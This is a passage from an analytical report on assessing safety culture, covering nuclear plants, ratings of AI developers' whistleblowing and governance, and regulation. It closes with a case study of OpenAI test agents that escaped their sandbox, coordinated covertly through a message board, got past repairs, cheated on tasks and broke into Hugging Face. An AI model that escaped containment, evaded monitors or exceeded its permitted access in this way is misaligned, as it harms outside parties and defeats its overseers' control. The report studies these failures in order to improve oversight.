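| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Safety concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Plants with better scores therefore performed somewhat better on several measures, but the differences were not large. The correlation between the scores and unplanned shutdowns in the following year was −0.27, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in those shutdowns.

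Inspectors decide whether to link a finding to a wider weakness, and their opinion of a plant may influence that decision. If so, the survey and the inspection both partly measure the plant's reputation. Shutdowns and chemical impurities depend less on anyone's opinion, so they are better evidence than inspection findings.

Among the hospital units that Amy Edmondson compared, those with more open supervisors reported more errors. At the nuclear plants, however, more reports to the NRC were associated with lower safety culture scores, especially for a questioning attitude (correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). Morrow and colleagues suggest that people go to the NRC when they have lost confidence in their own plant's procedures. An assessor should therefore count internal and external reports separately.

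Timing is also a problem because the 2010 figures cover the whole year. Some of the shutdowns happened before staff answered the questions and may have influenced their answers. The 2011 figures avoid this, but a plant with long-standing problems in 2010 probably still had some of them a year later. The study did not test whether the survey predicts anything that the previous year's performance would not. For an assessor who already has those records, that is the most important question in deciding whether a survey is worth the cost.

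Morrow and colleagues do not claim that culture caused the differences, and they say there is no established threshold between a healthy and an unhealthy score. The average plant scored 5.61 out of 7. A score of 5.8 would put a company above this average on these questions, but it would not show that the company is safe.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

Most of the evidence concerns falls, cuts and other injuries that happen often enough to count. A good record on these does not establish that an organisation controls its most dangerous technology. The safety shoes and handrails that prevent injuries would not have kept the Three Mile Island reactor from melting. The nuclear study partly supports this distinction. Staff accidents were the only measure that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year, while unplanned shutdowns correlated with it in both.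 However, plants that scored better on decision-making and a questioning attitude did have fewer staff accidents in 2011.

Disasters are too rare for the same kind of study. In an invented example, half of 63 plants have a strong culture and a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and the other half have a weak culture and a one in 1,000 chance. Despite this tenfold difference in risk, there would be only about one disaster every 29 years on average across all 63 plants. Researchers would need several disasters to see the pattern, and by then the plants and their cultures would have changed.

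In October 2004, the Norwegian government asked accident investigators to review the safety of civil aviation during a period of change. In their 2005 report, quoted by Lofquist, the investigators warned that the low number of accidents and serious incidents made a judgement "difficult, if not impossible". An industry with a good safety record therefore has little accident data for predicting whether that record is about to get worse.

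The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, names the Millstone and Davis-Besse nuclear plants as places where workers could not raise concerns freely and severe safety problems followed. A poor safety culture could plausibly lead to disaster in this way, but the group chose these plants because they had problems, so the cases do not show how often it does.

Researchers rely on precursors, smaller events that could be the first steps towards a disaster. Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable choice because the accident at Three Mile Island began with one, and a plant with fewer of them gives its operators fewer chances to make a disastrous mistake. But a count of shutdowns leaves out what turned that one into a meltdown, such as a misleading indicator light and a neglected memo. To judge those, an assessor has to examine the control room and trace what happened to earlier warnings.

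## What outsiders can learn about safety culture at AI developers

An assessor needs access to the inside of a company to trace what happened to an earlier warning. The panel that reviewed Boeing had that access because Congress had required the review. Outsiders who study AI developers usually work from published policies, press reports and the accounts of current or former staff. Someone chose to release each of these sources, and that choice affects how much outsiders can learn from them about a developer's safety culture.

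### Two ratings of company policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

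The area closest to safety culture is governance and accountability. It covers the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and whether staff can in practice raise concerns without fear. To judge the policy's quality, the institute scored 29 items from 0 to 10, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether they hear back within three months.

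*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined only the frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, who work at the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three criteria concern culture: what leaders say about risk, whether staff consider it in their daily work, and whether they can speak up. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores below are for older frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

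| Company | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Risk governance (Stelling and colleagues) | Speaking up (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 35% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | 11% | 10% or less |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 15% | 10% or less |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | Not rated | Not rated |
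| xAI | F | 1.0 | 16% | 75% |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | Not rated | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated |

Both ratings put Anthropic first among these companies, but they disagree sharply about xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for promising in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The institute looked for a full policy with reporting channels, deadlines and specific protections, and found very few of them. The opposite happened with OpenAI, which promises to protect staff from retaliation in its separate policy on raising concerns but not in its framework. Each score may fairly describe the documents behind it, but neither shows what happens to an employee who objects to a launch.

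The ratings also seem to conflict on how Anthropic handles complaints about its executives. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with a commitment to pass complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, to members of the board. The institute gives Anthropic zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The two groups used different documents, and a channel for complaints about one officer may not cover the others. The ratings therefore leave it unclear whether an employee could use a separate channel to complain about the chief executive.

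### How silence affects a score

When the institute finds no information about an item on its whistleblowing list, it scores the item as zero. This matters most for the items on how a company runs and checks its reporting system, which make up a fifth of the score. Anthropic has zero for all of them. If it did everything on that part of the list but had not disclosed it, its true score would be 7.7 instead of 5.7. This possible two-point error is twice the gap between Anthropic and Meta.

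Google DeepMind scores slightly higher than OpenAI for its policy, although only OpenAI publishes its policy. Google described its policy in the questionnaire, and the institute cannot verify such answers. The information-sharing grade, which counts towards a company's overall grade, also depends on whether the company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline both and still take its staff's warnings seriously.

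Disclosure can also lower a grade. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. The recommendation is sensible, but the other eight companies avoided it by not explaining their own practices, and some of them may do the same or worse.

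Stelling and colleagues acknowledge similar problems. A company with good practices will score badly if its framework is short, and one that makes promises will score well even if it breaks them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them. The method also checks whether a framework mentions a practice, not whether the practice is any good. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can at least check whether the scoring was generous.

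The most useful findings in both works are about who has authority. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies with an executive whose main job was to manage these risks. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might review a decision, while the next version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Google may still use the same councils, but an outsider can no longer tell who decides. Each finding describes a lasting condition that could affect many releases, and a later document can confirm or correct it. A letter grade that combines such facts with press reports about unrelated employment disputes is much harder to interpret. The institute warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documented practices.

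### What the law asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced of these models, and one provision, Measure 8.3, asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code gives examples of what this looks like:

- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's framework;
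- staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately;
- the company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The second example is good because it treats the use of a reporting channel as a healthy sign. A company that received no reports could not cite this example. But "and/or" joins the items, so a company can choose among them. The company also designs and runs its own survey, and the Code sets no minimum for the response rate or for how many people must feel comfortable.

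A company-wide survey threshold can be met even when the people most likely to have safety concerns are afraid to raise them. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If a developer had 400 employees, and all 40 safety staff disagreed while everyone else agreed, the result would be 90%, well above the threshold.

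The public may never see such a survey. Companies must keep records of how they follow the chapter and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. They only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is optional, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could not demand information or order a recall under these rules until 2 August 2026, so evidence from enforcement will take time to appear.

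The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the chapter's drafting. They thought that EU law still left gaps in whistleblower protection, and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for disclosures about AI, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. This would help staff who do not trust their employer's channel and give the regulator evidence that the company had not selected.

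The Code's rules on serious incidents are less suited to finding systemic factors. After a death, for example, a company must send a first report within ten days, including the chain of events that led to the death. A later report must contain a "root cause analysis" of the model's outputs and the factors behind them, such as the user's inputs or a failed safeguard. A company may add that its evaluators had run out of time, and the European Commission also asks for patterns in near misses. But a company could fill in every required item without mentioning its own organisation.

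California's SB 53, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, protects covered employees who tell the authorities that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must also let them report such concerns internally and anonymously, and must give them monthly updates on its investigation and response.

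Many systemic factors would not meet the first condition. An evaluator who notices that the team gets less time before each successive launch has seen a dangerous trend but probably cannot show a specific and substantial danger. The second condition may help, because SB 53 also covers breaches of a company's own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires eight tests and the company runs six, the evaluator can report a clear breach. A vague framework leaves less to report, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. They add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

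A legal duty, like a company policy, shows outsiders only that a company should have a channel for raising concerns. Boeing had such a channel, but its employees did not trust it. The monthly updates under SB 53 could provide better evidence, because a company that keeps them will have a dated record of how long it took to respond to each concern and what it did.

### Audits with access to staff and records

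*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI developers using confidential information. The auditors would assess whole organisations, because harm can arise from how models, hardware and governance interact, even if a company never releases the model. They could interview staff, read governance records and see how the company divides its computing power. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators.

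The proposal distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little beyond a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

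For safety culture, even the second level would be a large improvement. An auditor who can choose whom to interview and compare the answers with the minutes of a launch meeting no longer depends on the company's own description. The audits companies had promised in their frameworks were narrower. Anthropic, for example, committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. In such a review, the outsiders could confirm that the invented developer had completed its summary form correctly without noticing that the form had no box for unfinished tests.

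Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as one of the parts of a company that change more slowly and suit occasional deep assessments. Auditors would monitor fast-changing software automatically. This fits the idea of culture as shared assumptions, which change slowly, but staff can lose confidence in their managers within weeks. The proposal also includes extra reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. It would make sense to hold them also when a company dismisses safety staff or reorganises a safety team.

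If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid conclusions that would lose it the next contract, and this could distort the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for research into other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from the growth of auditing, but the case for outside checks does not depend on their motives. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

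Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute reports that its experts welcomed this but warned that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. How much these audits reveal about safety culture will depend largely on whether auditors must speak to staff or only read the company's documents.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can describe things that aren't in any written policy, such as what a manager said when an evaluator asked for more time. But the public hears mainly from people in conflict with their employer, and usually cannot see either side's evidence.

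On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

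Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. Reason's substitution test helps identify the missing facts. If other researchers in the same role regularly gave METR similar information and no manager objected, dismissing these three would be strong evidence against a just culture. If the three shared information their colleagues knew was off limits and had refused to share, the dismissals would be much weaker evidence. Outsiders do not know what the three sent, what the rules allowed or how OpenAI had treated earlier breaches that had nothing to do with safety.

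The effect on the remaining staff is the same whoever is right. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's way of communicating about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators are permitted may avoid them all. OpenAI could test for this by comparing the number of safety concerns that staff raised in the months before and after the announcement, but it would also need to ask them anonymously why the number had changed.

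This was the second disputed dismissal of the year. In January, OpenAI had dismissed an executive who opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination as the reason. The Future of Life Institute lists this case in its record of how OpenAI treats dissent. Two cases with contested facts do not establish a pattern, especially since outsiders don't know how many employees objected to something that year and kept their jobs.

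### Open dissent and silent companies

The number of public complaints depends on how many people have a concern and how likely each of them is to speak publicly, so a company with fewer public critics can have more worried employees. Suppose 20 employees at one company have a serious safety concern and half of them say so publicly, while 100 employees at another have one but only 5% do. The first company will have ten public critics and the second five, although the second has five times as many worried employees.

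Contracts can discourage staff from speaking publicly about their employer. In 2024, several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI, and a dispute followed over agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising the company and put their shares at risk. Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses that July. Meta enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who had written a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and each breach could cost her $50,000. Her case does not concern AI safety, but any Meta employee considering speaking publicly will know what happened to her.

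People who leave an AI developer are not a representative sample of its staff. Those who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, and those who leave for a better job rarely explain their reasons publicly. Employees who stay may be satisfied, or they may be waiting for their shares to become valuable. The rate of departures can also mislead without a comparison. If three members of a safety team of 60 resign in a year, they may receive a lot of attention, but that 5% loss would be unremarkable at a company that loses 15% of its staff every year.

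Which employees speak publicly affects how common a concern appears, but it does not make any individual account false. If a former employee describes a specific launch, names a test that nobody finished and has a message to prove it, the account is good evidence about that launch whether or not most colleagues agree. The value as evidence of a general claim that a company has stopped caring about safety depends much more on who makes it.

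The institute treats frequent leaks as a bad sign, because a company that deals with concerns internally gives its staff less reason to go to the press. This is plausible, but a company can also prevent leaks by frightening its staff. The lack of publicly reported cases of retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, together with the company's decision to give up restrictive clauses, is mildly encouraging. The same absence of cases would mean very little at a company that publishes no policy and restricts what its staff may say.

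### The Preparedness team

Outsiders can also watch how a company organises its safety work. OpenAI's Preparedness team had been responsible for assessing catastrophic risks under the company's framework. The company denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026, though the two accounts may describe the same reorganisation.

Moving safety staff into other teams can help them learn of problems sooner, because they work beside the engineers instead of receiving a finished model. It can also make them less independent if the manager who sets the launch date now decides their pay. An organisation chart shows the new reporting lines but not which effect is stronger.

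Outsiders can judge whether a change to a developer's safety process matters partly by tracing how a document moves through the company. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI put its test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders. A change to this process may matter little if somebody still combines the results for all the risks and the group still receives them early enough to delay a launch. But if each risk area now reports separately and nobody compares the results, OpenAI could miss a danger that involves two areas, such as a model that is good at both breaking into computers and hiding what it is doing.

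The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so its grade for OpenAI does not reflect the reorganisation, the October dismissals or the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Outsiders have far less evidence about other companies, and much of it is not about AI safety. For Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute cites three recent disputes. An AI engineer told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. A sales employee at Google UK claimed that the company had retaliated after she reported a manager's behaviour, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. A former director at Google Cloud, another division, made a similar complaint about a supervisor. Only the first case involves DeepMind staff, and it is about the ethics of military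 contracts. None of the disputes shows how DeepMind responds when an evaluator reports that a model may be dangerous.

The strongest evidence about Meta is a ruling by the US National Labor Relations Board that some of the company's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. Because an outside body examined the facts, readers don't have to choose between the company's word and an employee's. Meta says it is developing a way for staff to report breaches of its AI framework anonymously. All such reports would eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk and an internal governance function. Staff may hesitate to report a breach if their complaint is about one of those two executives.

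xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire in 2026. The main item in its record is a leak from July 2025, when anonymous employees told Business Insider about a project that asked more than 200 staff to record their faces to help train the company's Grok model. Their concern was privacy. The leak suggests that some employees preferred a journalist to an internal channel, but not why. The institute's experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This does not prove that there is none, though a company with such a team would have had good reason to mention it.

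For DeepSeek and Z.ai, the institute found no whistleblowing policy and no public reports of whistleblowing, retaliation, leaks or disputes over contracts. Z.ai answered the questionnaire but skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The French developer Mistral says it has a whistleblowing policy but does not publish it, and there is no public record of incidents there either. An F for these companies reflects a lack of information as much as evidence of poor practice.

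Alibaba's record contains one case, from 2021. An employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaint. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later also dismissed her for damaging its reputation, along with ten people who had spread her account inside the company. The case is old and does not involve AI, but it is direct evidence that Alibaba dismissed people who publicised a complaint. How much it shows about Alibaba today depends on whether the company has since changed its practice, which outsiders cannot see.

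The institute warns against comparing Chinese and American companies on voluntary commitments alone. Chinese developers must register algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments, so they may have less reason to publish commitments of their own. Those rules deal largely with content, data and labelling. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, so even full access to the official files might reveal little about how a developer handles warnings about such risks.

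### Weighing the public evidence

Evidence of a poor safety culture is strong only if it is much more likely to appear at a company with a poor culture than at one with a good culture. Suppose staff publicly dissent in a given year at 60% of companies with a poor culture and 40% of those with a good one. An observer who started with even odds and then learned of such dissent should raise the probability of a poor culture only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose an independent body confirms a case of retaliation at 20% of companies with a poor culture and 2% of the others. An observer who started with even odds and learned of such a case should raise the probability to 91%. These figures are invented, but confirmed retaliation is probably stronger evidence than public dissent.

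By this standard, the Labor Board's ruling on Meta's contracts is better evidence than any of the letter grades, although it covers only one aspect of Meta's safety culture. OpenAI's two disputed dismissals deserve more weight than ordinary criticism from former staff, because the company admits to the dismissals, but less weight than a confirmed case of retaliation. The published policies are good evidence of who has formal authority to stop a release. For Mistral and most of the Chinese developers, the available evidence should change an observer's earlier estimate very little.

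An assessment with access to the company could resolve many of these uncertainties from records that probably already exist:

| What outsiders can see | What they cannot tell | Internal evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher loses a job after a dispute | Whether the company punished misconduct or disagreement | How managers treated other staff who broke the same rule |
| Safety staff resign publicly | Whether they are typical | Resignation rates and exit interviews for safety staff and for everyone else |
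| The company has a whistleblowing policy | Whether staff trust it | The number of reports, how long each one waited and what changed as a result |
| A safety team disappears from the organisation chart | Whether its members lost influence | Who could delay a release, and who set their pay, before and after the change |
| Nobody complains in public | Whether staff are content or afraid | An anonymous survey that separates safety staff from the rest, and the contracts people sign when they leave |

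The company could still influence such an assessment by choosing the interviewees or having its lawyers brief them, as some of Boeing's employees reported. The assessor should therefore pick names at random from a full staff list, interview all or most of a small safety team, and include people who left in the past two years.

The records may also be incomplete, because a concern that a manager dismissed in conversation may never have been written down. An assessor can estimate how much is missing by asking interviewees which objections they remember from the last few releases, then looking for each one in the company's log. If they describe twelve objections and the log contains three of them, the board has seen at most about a quarter of the disagreement.

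## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident is a useful test for systemic accident models because OpenAI has published dates for what its staff noticed and decided beforehand, which outsiders rarely learn. But most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and everyone who studies the incident already knows the outcome.

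### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
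| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents caused an internal service to fail | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it with some weaknesses removed |
| 7 July | The tests resumed | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the hack affected its own data |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Staff stopped the tests, connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed OpenAI's role the next day |

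The enquiry of 17 July shows that OpenAI was far from suspecting its own models. Even after the company understood what had happened, it needed time to stop everything involved. Staff reported shutting down all work with the models most responsible by 23 July, then finding another copy in use and shutting it down on 29 July.

In late May, one team at OpenAI knew that the company's models were reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states, less accurately, that the company "knew". OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although responders had found the board eight days earlier.

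OpenAI described these signals differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says "should have" instead, which, unlike "could have", admits a failure. It adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

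### The warning from two employees

On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident. In emails seen by the newspaper, the employees said they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the *Times* article.

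The emails are valuable evidence because the senders wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. The claim that nothing changed is weaker, since it depends on two anonymous people. It is also unclear which tests they meant and what monitoring they wanted.

OpenAI later listed missing monitoring among the causes of the incident. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so good results on that incident are partly to be expected. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

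*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives further details from the *Times* article. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. This suggests that an investigator should ask Brockman and Stuckey about the emails, though it does not establish that either of them replied.

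### Complex, but not tightly coupled

Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the way the incident began. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, but they shared an internal service and used it to exchange messages and pool their discoveries. Nobody had planned this, and anyone who looked at one agent at a time would have missed the coordination.

One decision also weakened several safeguards at once. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that protect its public products. Anyone who counted these safeguards as separate layers would have underestimated the risk, as they would for the rushed organisation whose three barriers all fail together.

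Companies can share such a weakness too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that models from Meta and Anthropic also broke into outside companies during tests. Both developers traced the break-ins to the same mistake by Irregular, a contractor that helped with the tests. If several developers depend on one contractor, their safety records are not independent.

Tight coupling is much harder to find. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to understand what was happening, but OpenAI had two weeks between the decision of 27 June and the break-in, and it could have stopped the test without endangering anyone. The accident was therefore avoidable by Perrow's standard. Events moved faster after the restart. The agents regained internet access within about a day and got into Hugging Face's systems three days later, but OpenAI took more than another week to find out. Whether a system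 has enough slack depends on how quickly people respond as well as on how fast the technology works.

To test Perrow's explanation properly, researchers would need to know how often agents interact in unplanned ways without causing harm. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, but it has not said how many tests included such communication and ended safely.

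Under Perrow's theory, the remedy is to separate the tests from each other and from the internet, and to run fewer agents at once if separation is impossible. OpenAI has adopted stricter isolation and also recommends several overlapping, independent controls. Perrow's warning that safety devices add complexity applies to these controls, but not to separation, which removes interactions.

### What the people in charge believed

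Leveson's control-based model focuses on the people who could have stopped the tests. On 27 June they did not give an order the situation required. On 7 July the tests resumed before the company understood what had gone wrong. The order to stop came on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Each matches one of the types of unsafe control action that an STPA would list.

The shared cause was probably a mistaken belief that the test environment would contain the models. The Decoder reports that they ran without the usual safeguards because OpenAI assumed they would stay inside. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) includes a similar explanation from the computer engineer Daniel Alabi, who said that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. Because new risks can arise during a long task, Alabi argued that people should reconsider whether to continue it whenever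 a new ability appears.

The belief could easily have survived the alert of 27 June. Responders traced the suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability, which is supposed to produce hacking, so they had an apparently innocent explanation for it.

Missing feedback also helps to explain the restart. In July, the responders saw that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they closed the weaknesses they knew about. Without the observations from May and June, they reasonably treated this as a fault in one service. A CAST analyst would say they had fixed a symptom, because the agents then got past the rebuilt service by a different route.

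OpenAI has not publicly disclosed whom, if anyone, the May team told. If the team told nobody, the company lacked a channel for such reports. If it told a manager who did nothing, the channel existed and the problem was that manager's beliefs or priorities. At least one kind of warning did reach executives, by email, so better channels alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI's organisational response follows this model closely. The company is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The changes add to the rule that staff should pause work when they cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

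The 30-minute rule requires the people who want to continue a test to show that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule alone might not have stopped that test, because the alert was not false, and responders correctly identified its cause but judged it acceptable. The new list of behaviours therefore matters more than the time limit, because it could make identifying the cause a reason to stop.

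### Had such warnings become normal?

Work continued after the sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July, much as NASA kept flying with damaged seals. The comparison works better here than in most discussions of AI because nobody has to infer the norm from common practice. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to use the internet freely or to communicate with each other.

OpenAI staff appear to have seen similar behaviour before. After the incident, an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts as early as May. OpenAI says this happened during unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. If so,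 the case for a lasting condition is stronger, because two separate activities led to the same outside company. The behaviour was not unique to OpenAI. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all contributed information.

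Normalisation also requires that people became used to the warnings, and there is little evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Vaughan could trace the process in NASA's records, but at OpenAI different people may have seen each signal without knowing about the others. In that case the problem was missing feedback rather than normalisation. The response to the outage also counts against normalisation, since staff opened a security incident, revoked the agents' access and warned the supplier of the affected software. The best evidence for normalisation is the decision of 27 June, when people saw a departure from the rules, examined it and let it continue.

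Counting earlier alerts could largely settle whether habit explains the decision to continue after the June alert. Suppose tests of hacking ability had set off 100 alerts, staff had stopped none of those tests, and the first 99 had caused no harm. The on-call staff would then have had a long record of apparently correct decisions to continue, and the hundredth alert would have looked like the rest. If the June alert was one of the first of its kind, habit cannot explain the decision.

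### Three ways to handle the restart

The accident models lead to different advice about 7 July. Someone who followed Perrow would have kept the tests off until each agent had its own environment. Leveson's approach would have allowed a restart once a person with authority had gathered every earlier report about these agents and checked whether the rebuilt service dealt with all of them. If the staff had become used to the behaviour in those reports, they might have read them and approved the restart anyway. In that case, someone outside the team should make the decision, and should require positive evidence that a restart is safe.

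These measures can interfere with each other. More monitoring produces more alerts, and if most are false, staff may learn to dismiss them. Requiring an outside reviewer to approve every small change slows down work on isolation. Isolation works even when people misjudge a warning, so it deserves priority where it is practical. But OpenAI had believed that its agents were already isolated, and someone must still notice when that belief becomes false.

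### A security failure or a problem with the models

Some security specialists think the incident requires no new theory. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI put models trained to find weaknesses into an environment not designed for hostile software. All the agents could reach one shared service that was connected to the internet. Security engineers have dealt with this problem for more than 30 years and normally assume that any enclosure will eventually fail. Horatau concludes that most mid-sized organisations would recognise similar faults in their own systems.

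The design flaw explains the agents' escape better than any of the systemic models do, and it points to cheap, specific repairs. It explains less well why a company with skilled security staff built the environment this way, or why the tests resumed two days after staff discovered a serious compromise. Horatau describes the failure as partly operational, and a systemic analysis examines those operations. The two explanations conflict only if an analyst treats the design flaw as the root cause and looks no further.

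OpenAI gives more weight to the behaviour of the models. It found that they cheated on their tasks, rarely gave up, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the specialists who built the test had suspected a few tasks might be impossible.

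Organisational conditions alone cannot explain everything the agents did. Some agents found the message board and declined to take part in the attack, although they worked in the same environment under the same managers. A model that stopped when it could not solve a task would not have tested the barriers.

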